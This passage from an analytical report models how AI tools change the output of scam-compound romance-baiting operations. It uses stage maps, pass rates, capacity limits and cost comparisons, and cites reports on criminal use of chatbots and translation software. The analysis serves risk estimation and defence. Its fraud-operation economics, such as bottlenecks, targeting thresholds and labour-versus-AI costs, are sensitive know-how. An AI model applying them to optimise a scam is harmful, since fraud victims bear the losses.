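Scam groups also pay for a lot of work outside the stages that targets pass through. *The Business of Exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025), a report for the research organisation Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, traces these payments using fieldwork from the first half of 2024. Wages reportedly ran from $300 to $700 a month, when groups paid them at all. The groups also buy trafficked workers from recruiters and other compounds, rent buildings, and pay for guards, internet access and software. One trafficking victim alleged that a compound manager in Cambodia paid the local police $30,000 a month. Bribes are mostly in cash and very hard to verify, so the costs recorded in a stage map will usually be too low.

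A second table can connect this work to the stages it affects.

| Support work | What it changes in the stage map | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | The number of workers, and so the capacity of several stages | Job advertisements |
| Translation between staff | Which workers a manager can employ and supervise | Messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers |
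| Fake platforms and documents | Pass rates in trust building and conversion | Forged passports, legal notices and trading screens; help with updating a website |
| Supervision and discipline | How many hours staff work, and how closely they follow the playbook | Records of debts and fines; reports on workers' behaviour |
| Premises, guards and bribes | Cost, and whether the site can operate at all | None reported |

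Cash-out stays in the main map even when outside launderers do it, because every stolen payment has to pass through it. Launderers keep a percentage of what they move, according to Amerhauser and Thill, so the cash-out row needs a fee as well as a capacity. A fake platform, by contrast, can serve many victims, and one insider told Gressel and colleagues that a copy cost a little over $200. At that price, a large group would save very little by using AI to build platforms more cheaply, though a more convincing platform could still raise the pass rate.

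Much of the evidence on administrative use comes from a network around Poipet, a Cambodian city near the Thai border. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how members used ChatGPT to draft internal announcements, translate messages between staff and create advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and work permits. They also kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes similar work at a scam centre likely based in Myanmar, where staff used the company's models to organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts.

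If AI-made job advertisements brought in ten more workers, trust building would gain capacity even if no message to a target improved. A test of how well AI persuades people would miss that gain. OpenAI does not report how many people answered the Poipet advertisements, so the size of the effect is unknown. The question about the 300-person organisation holds staff numbers constant to exclude this effect, so an analyst who wants to count it would have to let staff numbers change.

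The Poipet network also ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. If workers move between scams, a map of the romance scam that counts the whole workforce will overstate that scam's capacity. As with "Date Bait", OpenAI could not verify the losses mentioned in the network's conversations, where individual victims were said to have lost thousands of dollars.

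### Software made for scam workers

Some groups use AI through specialised software instead of ordinary chatbot accounts. C4ADS interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines and examined two sets of tools they used. One set translated conversations in over 100 languages and could translate the chat logs into Chinese for supervisors. It also included a chatbot that suggested replies to help workers stay in character. The other set let workers track targets and pass them to colleagues, wrote automated replies, and produced AI reports on employees' behaviour. It also tracked emotional shifts in targets' replies, which C4ADS thinks managers could use to judge workers' performance.

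Translation of this kind changes recruitment as well as trust building, because a group can hire people who don't speak the target's language. C4ADS relied heavily on the vendors' marketing and source code, which are good evidence of what the tools offered but don't show how many groups paid for them, which functions workers used or whether victims lost more money as a result. One of the tools connected to more than 20 American, French and Chinese models and model providers, so a single AI company would see only part of its use.

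More recent evidence also points to assistance. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber, who leads a TD Bank team that studies criminal groups, demonstrated translation software, reply generators and a system for tracking victims. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) reports that Huber stressed that the tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate it. The article is a trade journalist's account of a talk and gives no figures for how many groups use the tools. Huber has spent years monitoring the channels where criminals communicate. This is a good way to find products for sale, but it could miss systems that groups build for themselves. The "Date Bait" group, for example, connected its own systems directly to OpenAI's models.

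For the 300-person organisation, "assistance" is therefore the better entry for trust building. The evidence supports both assistance and a chatbot for first contact, so that stage could reasonably have a version for each.

Records from the tracking systems could eventually supply the missing numbers. The system Huber demonstrated follows each victim through the stages of the fraud and sets a daily number of people for workers to contact. The "Date Bait" workers had ChatGPT produce daily reports that listed each target's status, the staff assigned and the amount they hoped to take. If police seized several months of such records, an analyst could calculate pass rates and the length of each stage directly, and check the reported takings against payments into the group's accounts.

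## Calculating the effect on the whole operation

Once a stage map has numbers in it, an analyst can calculate how much victims lose to the operation, both at baseline and with AI. Dividing the loss with AI by the baseline loss gives the realised uplift. A first version of the calculation can use pass rates alone. The next version must include capacities, because improving an earlier stage doesn't increase the output of a stage that is already full.

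### From contacts to losses

The simplest model multiplies the number of people contacted by the pass rate of every stage and by the average loss:

$$\text{loss} = N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n \times L$$

Here *N* is the number of contacts in a period, each *p* is the pass rate of one stage, and *L* is the mean loss per victim. For example, an invented operation contacts 100,000 people a month, and 2% of them reply. Of those who reply, 10% seem worth pursuing, and 10% of those come to trust the persona enough for a hand-off to the closers, the senior staff who obtain the money. Half of the people who are handed off pay, so 10 people lose an average of $20,000 each, or $200,000 in total. The model is a version of the risk formula that Murray and colleagues use, with contacts as the frequency, the pass rates as the probability and the mean loss as the harm.

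Each pass rate has to be conditional on the earlier stages, meaning that it describes only the people who got through them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the rule for a cyberattack:

$$P(s) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

The left side is the probability that the whole attack succeeds. The right side is the product of the probabilities that each step succeeds, given that all earlier steps succeeded.

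In the invented operation, 10% of the people who reply qualify. Suppose the rate is higher among everyone contacted, at 20%, because people with savings are less likely to answer strangers. An analyst who applied the 20% to the replies would expect 400 qualified replies instead of 200 and would double the estimated loss. An analyst could make the same mistake with experimental results. The volunteers in the seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues had agreed to chat with a stranger every day, so the analyst can't use the share who did what their partner asked as the pass rate among people who answered a wrong-number text.

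Some work has no pass rate of its own. A fake investment website, for example, is built before any target sees it, and the same site is used for all of them. When SaferAI's researchers modelled a criminal who steals and sells logins, they gave the preparatory steps a success rate of 100% and counted any benefit from AI in the later steps that good preparation would help. In a fraud model, a more convincing website would likewise appear as a higher pass rate at conversion.

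A group with several lures needs a separate reply rate for each. If the lures reach different people, the analyst adds up the replies before the next stage, since the same workers have to answer them all. If two lures reach the same people, a simple sum counts some of them twice. Murray and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the chances of failure:

$$P(\text{at least one works}) = 1 - (1 - p_A)(1 - p_B)$$

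With reply rates of 2% and 3%, the formula gives 4.94%. But it treats the two chances as independent, and someone who ignores texts from strangers may well ignore strangers on dating sites too. The true figure could be as low as 3%, if everyone who answers the text would also answer on the dating site.

### Adding capacity

Multiplying pass rates treats every stage as able to handle whatever arrives. Real stages have a limited number of staff, so each one processes the smaller of two numbers:

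$$\text{cases processed} = \min(\text{arrivals}, \text{capacity})$$

The cases processed, multiplied by the stage's pass rate, become the arrivals at the next stage. Suppose the invented operation has room for 200 conversations a month and its closers can take 25 cases. Then:

$$\text{payers} = 0.5 \times \min\big(25,\; 0.10 \times \min(200,\; 100{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.10)\big)$$

All 200 qualified people who arrive get a conversation. Twenty of them reach hand-off, the closers take all 20, and 10 pay. The baseline loss is still $200,000, so the limits make no difference until a stage improves.

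Economists use the same structure to study automation in ordinary firms. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, all of which a firm must complete to make one unit. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such steps "weak links". In its model, total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if the output of every other task is unlimited.

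AI can change a stage's pass rate, its capacity or both. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in cybercrime between capability uplift, which comes from better skills, and throughput uplift, which comes from greater scale and speed. A tool that drafts replies could make a worker both more convincing and faster. The analyst should enter these changes separately because they affect different parts of the formula.

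### A worked example

Suppose AI could change the invented operation in one of three ways. It could double the share of people who reply from 2% to 4%, double the number of conversations the operation can handle from 200 to 400, or raise the share of conversations that reach hand-off from 10% to 15%. The table shows the monthly results.

| Change | Qualified replies | Conversations | Reach hand-off | Closers take | Payers | Loss | Realised uplift |
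|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 10 | $200,000 | – |
| Replies doubled | 400 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 10 | $200,000 | 1.0× |
| Conversation capacity doubled | 200 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 10 | $200,000 | 1.0× |
| Both doubled | 400 | 400 | 40 | 25 | 12.5 | $250,000 | 1.25× |
| Trust success raised to 15% | 200 | 200 | 30 | 25 | 12.5 | $250,000 | 1.25× |
| All three changes | 400 | 400 | 60 | 25 | 12.5 | $250,000 | 1.25× |
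| All three, with room for 60 cases at the closers | 400 | 400 | 60 | 60 | 30 | $600,000 | 3.0× |

Doubling the replies has no effect on its own, because 200 of the 400 qualified people never get a conversation. Adding only conversation capacity doesn't help either, because there are no extra people to talk to. Making both changes brings 40 people to hand-off, but the closers have time for only 25. The closers' time also limits the gain from better trust building. With all three changes, 60 people reach the closers, who turn away 35.

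Multiplying the improvements in the two pass rates gives 2 × 1.5 = 3×, which is correct only if no stage runs out of capacity, as in the last row. Including the doubled conversation capacity would give 6×, which is wrong even when the closers have plenty of time. Capacity is not a pass rate, and here the added capacity only lets through the extra replies that the first factor of two already counts.

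The question about the 300-person organisation holds the senior staff constant, so for a group like this one the answer would be 1.25×. Over time, the group could use some of the extra $50,000 a month to hire more closers and move towards 3×.

Cash-out would add another limit, measured in dollars rather than cases. If the launderers could move only $220,000 a month, and the group stopped taking payments beyond that, the realised uplift could not exceed 1.1×.

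Using monthly averages also overlooks some lost cases. If hand-offs average 25 a month but arrive at random, some months will bring 30 and others 20. Closers who can take 25 a month and can't save the surplus for later would handle only about 23 on average, assuming a Poisson distribution (the standard model for independent random arrivals). A one-month comparison could also miss the effect entirely if trust building takes six weeks, because extra replies in January can't produce payments until mid-February at the earliest.

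### Dividing the credit between changes

A company or police force may want to know how much each change contributed. In the example, all three changes together add 2.5 payers a month. Better trust building alone would add 2.5, and so would the extra replies and capacity as a pair. Adding those two results would overstate AI's effect as five extra payers a month instead of 2.5.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, solves this by averaging. MathWorld's *Shapley Value* defines it as a player's expected marginal contribution over all possible orders. Here the players are the three changes. The analyst introduces the changes one at a time, records how many payers each one adds, and repeats this for every order.

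| Order of adding the changes | Credit to replies | Credit to conversation capacity | Credit to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, capacity, trust | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Replies, trust, capacity | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Capacity, replies, trust | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Capacity, trust, replies | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Trust, replies, capacity | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Trust, capacity, replies | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.67 |

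Trust gets 1.67 of the 2.5 extra payers, and the other two changes get 0.42 each (the figures add up to 2.5 before rounding). For a larger number of changes, the general formula is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In this formula, *N* is the set of all *n* changes, *S* is any group of changes that leaves out change *i*, |*S*| is the number of changes in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the number of extra payers *S* produces. The fraction is the probability that exactly the changes in *S* come before change *i* in a random order. The credits add up to the total, and two changes that contribute equally get equal credit.

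The credits apply only to the operation they were calculated for. If the closers already had room for 60 cases, the three AI changes would add 20 payers, and each change would get credit for 6.67 of them. If the group had to hire closers to make that room, hiring would count as a fourth change and get credit for 5.6 of the 20, leaving 4.8 for each AI change. An analyst who left hiring out would wrongly credit its 5.6 payers to AI.

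A Shapley credit also differs from the amount that would disappear if someone reversed the change, which matters when choosing safeguards. Without the better trust building, the original example would still have 12.5 payers, because the extra replies and capacity would fill the closers' time anyway.

In a model with no capacity limits, the calculation is much shorter. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies Shapley values to the logarithm of the total risk, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Each factor's credit is then simply the logarithm of its own improvement, whatever the order. If every factor improves, its share is:

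$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\ln u_i}{\ln u_1 + \ln u_2 + \dots + \ln u_n}$$

where *u* is the ratio by which a factor improves. For a 2× change and a 1.5× change, the shares are 0.693/1.099 = 63% and 0.405/1.099 = 37%.

The same method works for the version in which the closers can take 60 cases. On the logarithmic scale, trust gets 37% and the other 63% splits evenly between replies and conversation capacity, because the doubling needs both. The earlier split into equal thirds used the number of payers rather than its logarithm. Either choice is defensible, but analysts who publish a share should state which one they used.

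SaferAI used this method to compare four factors in its nine cybercrime models: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. No factor contributed the most in every model, and attempts per attacker never did. The estimators' reasons for this included a greater risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure. For all but one of the models, the only estimators were language models playing the part of experts, so this is weak evidence about real criminals. Still, it suggests that analysts shouldn't assume AI mainly increases the number of attempts.

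### How far labour savings can go

AI may also let a group steal the same amount with fewer people. In the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff did first contact and trust building and 13% did everything else. Suppose AI makes each person in the larger group *k* times as productive and doesn't help the others. The share of the original staff needed for the same output is:

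$$\text{staff needed} = 0.13 + \frac{0.87}{k}$$

Output per worker rises by one divided by that number.

| Productivity in first contact and trust building (*k*) | Staff needed, from 300 | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | about 170 | 1.8× |
| 10× | about 65 | 4.6× |
| Unlimited | 39 | 7.7× |

The last row is an upper limit, because even if software did all the first contact and trust building, the group would still need the other 13%, and 1/0.13 is about 7.7. This calculation is known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law, which gives the most that extra processors can speed up a program when part of it has to run in sequence. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies the law to people who direct AI agents and treats the decisions that need human judgement as the part that can't be sped up.

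*k* has to account for the time people spend working with the AI. Liang counts the effort of instructing it, checking its output, correcting errors and breaking the work into pieces it can manage. Suppose a worker needs ten minutes to write a reply alone, but with AI spends four minutes pasting in the conversation, reading the draft and fixing it. Then *k* is 2.5, however quickly the model writes. The worker's time limits *k* unless the AI replaces the worker entirely (substitution).

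The gain from better models could be uneven. In Demirer and colleagues' theory, AI can do several neighbouring steps in a row while a person checks only the last one. Adding a step to the run requires no extra check, but it adds some risk of failure. An improvement may therefore save little labour until models are reliable enough for long runs, when the firm can reorganise the work and save a lot at once. For this reason, an analyst shouldn't estimate next year's *k* by extending a line through the last two years' values.

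Demirer and colleagues also tested their theory on data about AI use in ordinary occupations and business processes. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, those where the suitable steps were scattered used AI for fewer of them. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) reaches a related conclusion from theory, that simple averages of each task's exposure to AI overstate job losses when the tasks depend on one another. The 87% figure is this kind of average. It gives the share of staff doing work that AI might do, so it doesn't show that 87% of them are replaceable.

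When AI helps some tasks more than others, the formula needs a term for each. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives the general form, in which each *w* is a task's share of the original work and each *s* is its speed-up:

$$\text{total speed-up} = \frac{1}{\frac{w_1}{s_1} + \frac{w_2}{s_2} + \dots}$$

Suppose the 87% is made up of 30% of all staff who do first contact and filtering and 57% who build trust (an invented split), and that AI makes the first set of workers 10 times as productive and the second 1.5 times. The operation then needs 0.13 + 0.30/10 + 0.57/1.5 = 0.54 of its original staff for the same output, so output per worker rises to 1.9 times its earlier level. An analyst who averaged the two speed-ups, weighted by staff, would get a *k* of 4.4 and a result of 3.1 times. That average gives too much weight to the fast task, which takes little time once AI speeds it up.

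### Output per worker and total output

Victims do not necessarily lose more when output per worker rises. If the group in the table keeps all 300 people and *k* is 2, it can steal 1.8 times as much only if it moves about 30 people out of first contact and trust building into the other jobs, such as closing and laundering, which would then have about 69 staff instead of 39.

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the whole economy, handles this uncertainty by calculating two extremes. One assumes people move freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones, which weakens the bottlenecks and gives a relatively aggressive estimate. The other assumes nobody moves, which the model's documentation calls extremely conservative. Scam compounds could be near either extreme. A team like the one Akshit described to Hansen, where one person could do every job, is close to the first.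 A group that reserves closing for senior staff is close to the second, so AI reduces the number of people it needs but doesn't raise its total output.

If people can shift their time between stages, pass rates may change as well. Gans and Goldfarb describe workers who spend the hours that automation frees on their remaining tasks and do them better. In a team like Akshit's, software that handled only the greetings could therefore raise the share of targets who pay, because the team would have more time for the final conversation. An analyst who assumed that AI affects only the stage where the group uses it would miss this effect.

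As *k* grows, extending AI to new work becomes more valuable than improving it where it already helps. Doubling *k* from 10 to 20 raises output per worker from 4.6 to 5.8 times the original. If AI instead made half of the remaining 13% ten times as productive, output per worker would rise to 6.3 times the original. Jones and Tonetti found a similar pattern in the history of American business. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines improving as fast as they did. (The match with the 87% of scam staff is a coincidence.) They used an AI research tool to estimate which tasks firms automated and when, and call that measurement "heroic", so the exact figure deserves little confidence.

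### Why headcount is not cost

A group that needs 43% fewer people saves less than 43% of its costs, because junior workers are the lowest-paid staff and the group has other bills. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each month 260 junior workers cost $800 each, the other 40 people cost $4,000 each, and buildings, guards and bribes cost $150,000.

| Monthly cost | Before AI | Half the junior workers | No junior workers and free AI |
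|---|---|---|---|
| Junior workers | $208,000 | $104,000 | $0 |
| Other staff | $160,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Buildings, guards and bribes | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| AI | $0 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Total | $518,000 | $434,000 | $310,000 |

Halving the junior workforce cuts costs by 16%. Even free software that replaced all 260 people would leave 60% of the costs in place. The amount stolen per dollar spent could therefore rise at most 1.7×, while output per worker could rise up to 7.7×. The 1.7× limit would be somewhat higher if a smaller workforce needed fewer guards and buildings.

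The price of AI can also cancel the saving, as it would if the AI that replaced half the junior workers cost $104,000 a month. The insiders described this situation when they said trafficked workers cost less than access to a model. To estimate savings, an analyst can use the same formula with shares of cost instead of shares of staff, and add the price of the AI.

Rodriguez and colleagues work with costs throughout, measuring how much AI could reduce the time, effort and knowledge each phase of a cyberattack requires. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities, because an analyst can always define a probability explicitly, whereas a single cost figure requires converting time, money and knowledge into one another. They concede that a cost-based model may offer a simpler notion of uplift. For fraud, an analyst can use pass rates and capacities to estimate how much victims lose, and costs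 to help judge whether the group would adopt the AI at all.

### Counting one effect at two stages

Murray and colleagues leave out any step that fails in the same ways as an earlier step, because including both would count the same failure twice. Improvements should also be counted only once. Suppose an experiment finds that AI-written conversations raise the share of targets who eventually pay from 5% to 7.5%. This 1.5× effect covers everything from the first conversation to the payment, so an analyst who enters it under both trust building and conversion would wrongly get 2.25×.

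Translation can cause double counting in a less obvious way. A group that starts writing in Spanish may send more messages, because it can contact more people, and get a higher reply rate, because Spanish speakers can now read its messages. If the analyst's reply rate covers all targets, including the Spanish speakers who used to ignore English messages, that rate already includes part of the gain. Adding all the Spanish speakers as new contacts would count that part twice. The analyst can avoid this by giving each language a separate row with its own contacts and reply rate.

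An analyst can also count time savings twice. If AI lets workers finish a conversation in three weeks instead of six, each worker can handle twice as many in a month. An analyst who doubles capacity for this reason and also halves the conversation length in the capacity formula will wrongly quadruple the capacity estimate.

### When a better lure brings worse leads

The worked example assumes that the later pass rates stay the same when the number of replies doubles. This simplifies the calculation but is often wrong, because the extra people who reply may differ from those who would have replied anyway.

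Herley argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) that fraudsters have a problem with false positives, people who take effort to pursue but never pay. An absurd opening message drives away almost everyone except the people most likely to believe the rest of the story. Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012) quotes Herley's prediction that a more plausible message would bring more replies, including more from people who might pay, but lower overall profit.

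The same result can occur in the invented operation. Suppose the better lure doubles the qualified replies from 200 to 400, but only 4% of the additional 200 would reach hand-off, compared with 10% of the original 200. The operation can still handle only 200 conversations, and the workers can't tell the two groups apart. The average pass rate falls to 7%, so 14 people reach hand-off and seven pay. Losses fall to $140,000, and the realised uplift is 0.7×.

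The harm could also increase. If workers can recognise the wealthier people among the 400 and pursue only those, the average loss might rise from $20,000 to $26,000 with the same ten payers, for a realised uplift of 1.3×. Doubling the replies can therefore reduce the harm, leave it unchanged or increase it, depending on who the extra people are and how well the group filters them.

Herley's argument is more convincing as a warning than as a description of what scammers do. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that the argument lacks data on success rates. Beginners might send most of the absurd messages because such messages are cheap and familiar, while a few groups with better stories make more money.

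AI may also weaken the reason for the filter. An unpromising reply can waste days of a worker's time, but it matters much less when software holds the first conversation, as in the "Date Bait" network. A group like that could use a more plausible lure and let the software sort the replies. To check whether this happens, an analyst would need separate pass rates at later stages for people who reply to the AI lure and people who reply to the old one. If only the overall reply rate is available, at least one version of the model should treat the extra replies as worth less than the original ones.

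## Finding the stage that limits the operation

An analyst with a complete stage map can find the limiting stage by adding one unit of capacity to each stage in turn and recalculating the output. In the worked example with all three AI changes in place, letting the closers handle one more case would add half a payer, or $10,000 in losses, while capacity for one more conversation would add nothing. Sometimes two stages limit the output together. At the baseline of the same example, extra replies and extra conversation capacity helped only when the group had both.

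Accounts of scam compounds give almost no capacities, so an analyst usually has to infer the limit from indirect signs.

### Queues, staffing and prices

| Sign | What suggests a limiting stage | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Queues | Cases wait before the stage while staff at the next one have time to spare | A deliberate pause, for example before asking for money |
| Filtering | The group drops people who might have paid | It fears they would go to the police |
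| Staffing | The group keeps hiring for the stage or moving people into it | It is replacing workers who escaped |
| Prices | The group pays more than before for the same work | The work has become riskier |
| Outsourcing | A supplier gets a large share of the takings | The supplier also bears the risk of arrest |

A queue is the most direct sign of the limiting stage, and a group's tracking records would show how long each case waited for a closer. Without such records, the best evidence is probably how workers filter their targets. The workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed dropped people who replied rarely or kept expressing doubts, because building trust took so many hours. A group with idle workers would have less reason to drop people who reply slowly, so time for building trust was probably scarce in these groups.

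Headcount is weaker evidence of which stage limits the operation. Most of the hours went to first contact and trust building, where 87% of staff worked, but a well-run group hires until no stage holds up the others, so its largest team may have as much spare time as its smallest. Recruitment is better evidence. The Poipet network's advertisements for "chatters" suggest that it wanted to handle more conversations, unless it was only replacing people who had left.

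Prices can show that something other than writing limits a stage. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the identity documents used to set up a profile often cost $70 to $100. If a platform closed one of a worker's accounts every week (an invented rate), replacements would cost roughly $300 to $430 a month, about as much as many workers' wages. The cost of accounts would then limit the lure, and AI that wrote better opening messages would not lower that cost.

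Outsourcing is harder to interpret. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) note in *Plug and Prey?* that buying services from specialists lowers the barriers for new criminals. *Crime is boring* describes cybercrime groups that hand tedious maintenance work to low-paid contractors. A group may therefore outsource a task because it is difficult, as with laundering, or because it is dull and cheap, and the price helps to distinguish the two.

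*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reports that many cybercriminals must automate administration, cashing out and customer management before they can grow. It covers the online cybercrime underground rather than organised crime groups, but scam compounds also faced the customer-management limit and got past it by using captive workers instead of software.

### What the spam studies found

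The best measurements of which stage limits an operation come from email spam. In spring 2008, researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages. People who clicked reached a copy of the advertised online pharmacy, which recorded attempts to buy but took no payments. Over 26 days, the network sent about 348 million of these pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted an estimated 83 million, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something.

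Only about one accepted email in 7,900 led to a visit, but a low pass rate matters little to a group that can send another million messages for almost nothing. Whether the response to the emails was the limiting stage therefore depended on the price of sending. The researchers had heard that spammers charged just under $80 per million messages. At that price, a customer would have paid more than $25,000 for a campaign that attracted $2,732 in attempted purchases. The researchers inferred that Storm's owners, who could afford to send at this pass rate, were probably behind the pharmacy campaign themselves.

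The researchers warned strongly against using their conversion rates in other contexts. The warning applies to romance-baiting, because six weeks of conversation has little in common with one email about pills.

Some of the same researchers then studied the businesses behind the spam, and in 2011 they reported on 120 attempted purchases from the advertised shops. They traced the payments for the 76 authorised orders to only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by the volume of spam. Almost 40% of the web addresses were registered through one company, but a spammer could buy a new address for under a dollar, while a new bank account for card payments took days or weeks to arrange. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, they found only one more bank.

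They concluded that payment was the best place to intervene, because replacement banks were scarce and slow to obtain. But a stage that is hard to replace is not necessarily the limiting stage. Nothing in the study suggests that the banks were at capacity, so adding another might not have increased pill sales, even though losing one would have hurt the business. The finding about banks doesn't transfer directly to romance-baiting, because its victims pay largely in cryptocurrency. The time and cost of replacing each stage would still be worth recording in the stage map.

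### When conversation becomes cheap

Herley's paper on implausible lures also contains a general rule about whom to pursue. Let *P* be the probability that a target will pay, *G* the net gain from a target who pays, and *C* the cost of pursuing one who doesn't. Pursuing the target is worthwhile if

$$P \cdot G > (1 - P) \cdot C, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad P > \frac{C}{G + C}$$

With a gain of $900 and a cost of $100, a group should pursue anyone with more than a 10% chance of paying. If AI reduced the cost to $10, the threshold would fall to about 1.1%. At zero cost, Herley writes, there is "little point in restraint".

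The effect on the number of victims depends on how well the group can recognise likely payers. Herley gives the example of an attacker who, shown one random payer and one random non-payer, picks out the payer 90% of the time. The table applies that example to 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 would pay if pursued. The first column of results uses Herley's figures for a gain of nine times the cost, and the second uses the same model but assumes the cost falls to one-eleventh.

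| People pursued | Gain is 9 times the cost | Gain is 99 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 340 | 818 |
| Would not pay | about 1,290 | about 18,000 |
| Total | about 1,630 | about 18,800 |

The group finds 2.4 times as many victims but holds nearly 12 times as many conversations. A human workforce could hardly grow that much, but software might.

The closers' time is still scarce, however, so a group that can have software talk to everyone can't send everyone to the closers. It would probably move its strictest filter from before trust building to just before the hand-off. The share of conversations that end in a hand-off would then fall because the group has become less selective about whom it talks to, but an analyst might take the fall as a sign that the AI is bad at building trust.

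### Six steps from invention to saturation

In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and describe six factors that determine how far a new crime can grow. The right-hand column applies these factors to romance-baiting with AI.

| Step | Possible example in romance-baiting |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | Messaging apps, cryptocurrency and models that write fluently in many languages |
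| Barriers to entry | Finding a model that will cooperate and someone to launder the money |
| Pathways to scale | More languages, and more conversations per worker |
| Bottlenecks | Closers' time, laundering and supervision |
| Ineffective defenders | Filters that see only friendly conversation |
| Saturation | Rival groups contact the same people, and the public learns to recognise the scam |

The framework separates barriers to entry from bottlenecks. AI that lowers a barrier lets new groups start, while AI that relieves a bottleneck lets existing groups steal more. An estimate for one organisation, like the 300-person example, covers only the effect of relieving bottlenecks.

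Money can be a bottleneck too. In a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers observe that criminals can't raise venture capital and must fund expansion from profits. Herley's paper shows how much this matters to a small group. Suppose an attack costs $20 and succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and each success brings in enough to make the attacks profitable on average. The attacker still has a 37% chance of spending $20,000 on 1,000 attempts without a single success. An established group can survive that loss, but a newcomer may run out of money before its first success. AI that makes attempts cheaper could therefore matter most to newcomers, provided they can also launder what they steal.

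### Google DeepMind's cost method

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind look for bottlenecks in cyberattacks by comparing costs. They choose a set of typical attacks, find the phases that are hardest or most expensive for the attacker, and test how much an AI model could reduce the cost of those phases. Finally, they combine the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher for models that could make attacks much cheaper.

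To check which phases cost the most, the researchers asked ten security experts at Google about repeating 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. For each phase, the experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses that a colleague of median skill would need without AI. The researchers valued the work at a salary of $500,000 and called any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck. Weaponisation, which includes writing the malicious software, averaged 36% of the total, and reconnaissance averaged 19%. The final phase, in which attackers carry out their aim, averaged 17.6%, but only 11% without the SolarWinds espionage attack of 2020, so one unusual attack in such a small sample can change which phases look important.

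The published results consist of a chart of possible cost reductions and the share of test challenges the model solved. They do not include the score. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google released in December 2024, solved 11 of 50 challenges. To estimate a cost saving from that result, an analyst would need to know how many hours of work each solved challenge replaces and what attackers would spend on the rest.

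A fraud analyst could define the score as the share of total cost that AI saves. The hypothetical group that halved its junior workforce cut its costs from $518,000 to $434,000 a month, a score of 16%. The analyst has to value labour at what the group actually pays. Using Google salaries would make trust building look very expensive, and would greatly overstate what a group that holds its workers captive would save by replacing them with AI.

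The 10% rule can also miss the limiting stage. If ten of that group's senior staff are closers at $4,000 a month each, they account for only 8% of its costs and don't count as a bottleneck, while the junior workers, at 40%, do. Yet if cases are waiting for the closers, replacing every junior worker with AI would not increase the amount stolen. The cost method shows where AI could save the most money, but an analyst needs to know each stage's capacity to find out whether victims would lose more.

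### Is coerced labour cheaper than AI?

To test the insiders' claim that trafficked workers cost less than access to a model, an analyst should compare the cost of one successful hand-off, meaning a target whom the closers accept. AI is cheaper if

$$\frac{c_{\text{AI}} + s_{\text{AI}}}{q_{\text{AI}}} < \frac{c_{\text{worker}} + s_{\text{worker}}}{q_{\text{worker}}}$$

Here *c* is the cost of holding one conversation, *s* is the cost of supervising it, and *q* is the share of conversations that end in a successful hand-off. For workers, *c* includes housing, food and guards as well as wages. For AI, it includes model fees and a share of the cost of building and maintaining the software. That share is smaller when a group holds many conversations.

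In the following invented example, a worker costs $800 a month and finishes 14 six-week conversations in that time, at about $57 each.

| | Worker | AI, equally successful | AI, half as successful | Free AI, half as successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | $57 | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Supervision | $8 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Share handed off | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Cost per hand-off | $650 | $500 | $1,000 | $600 |

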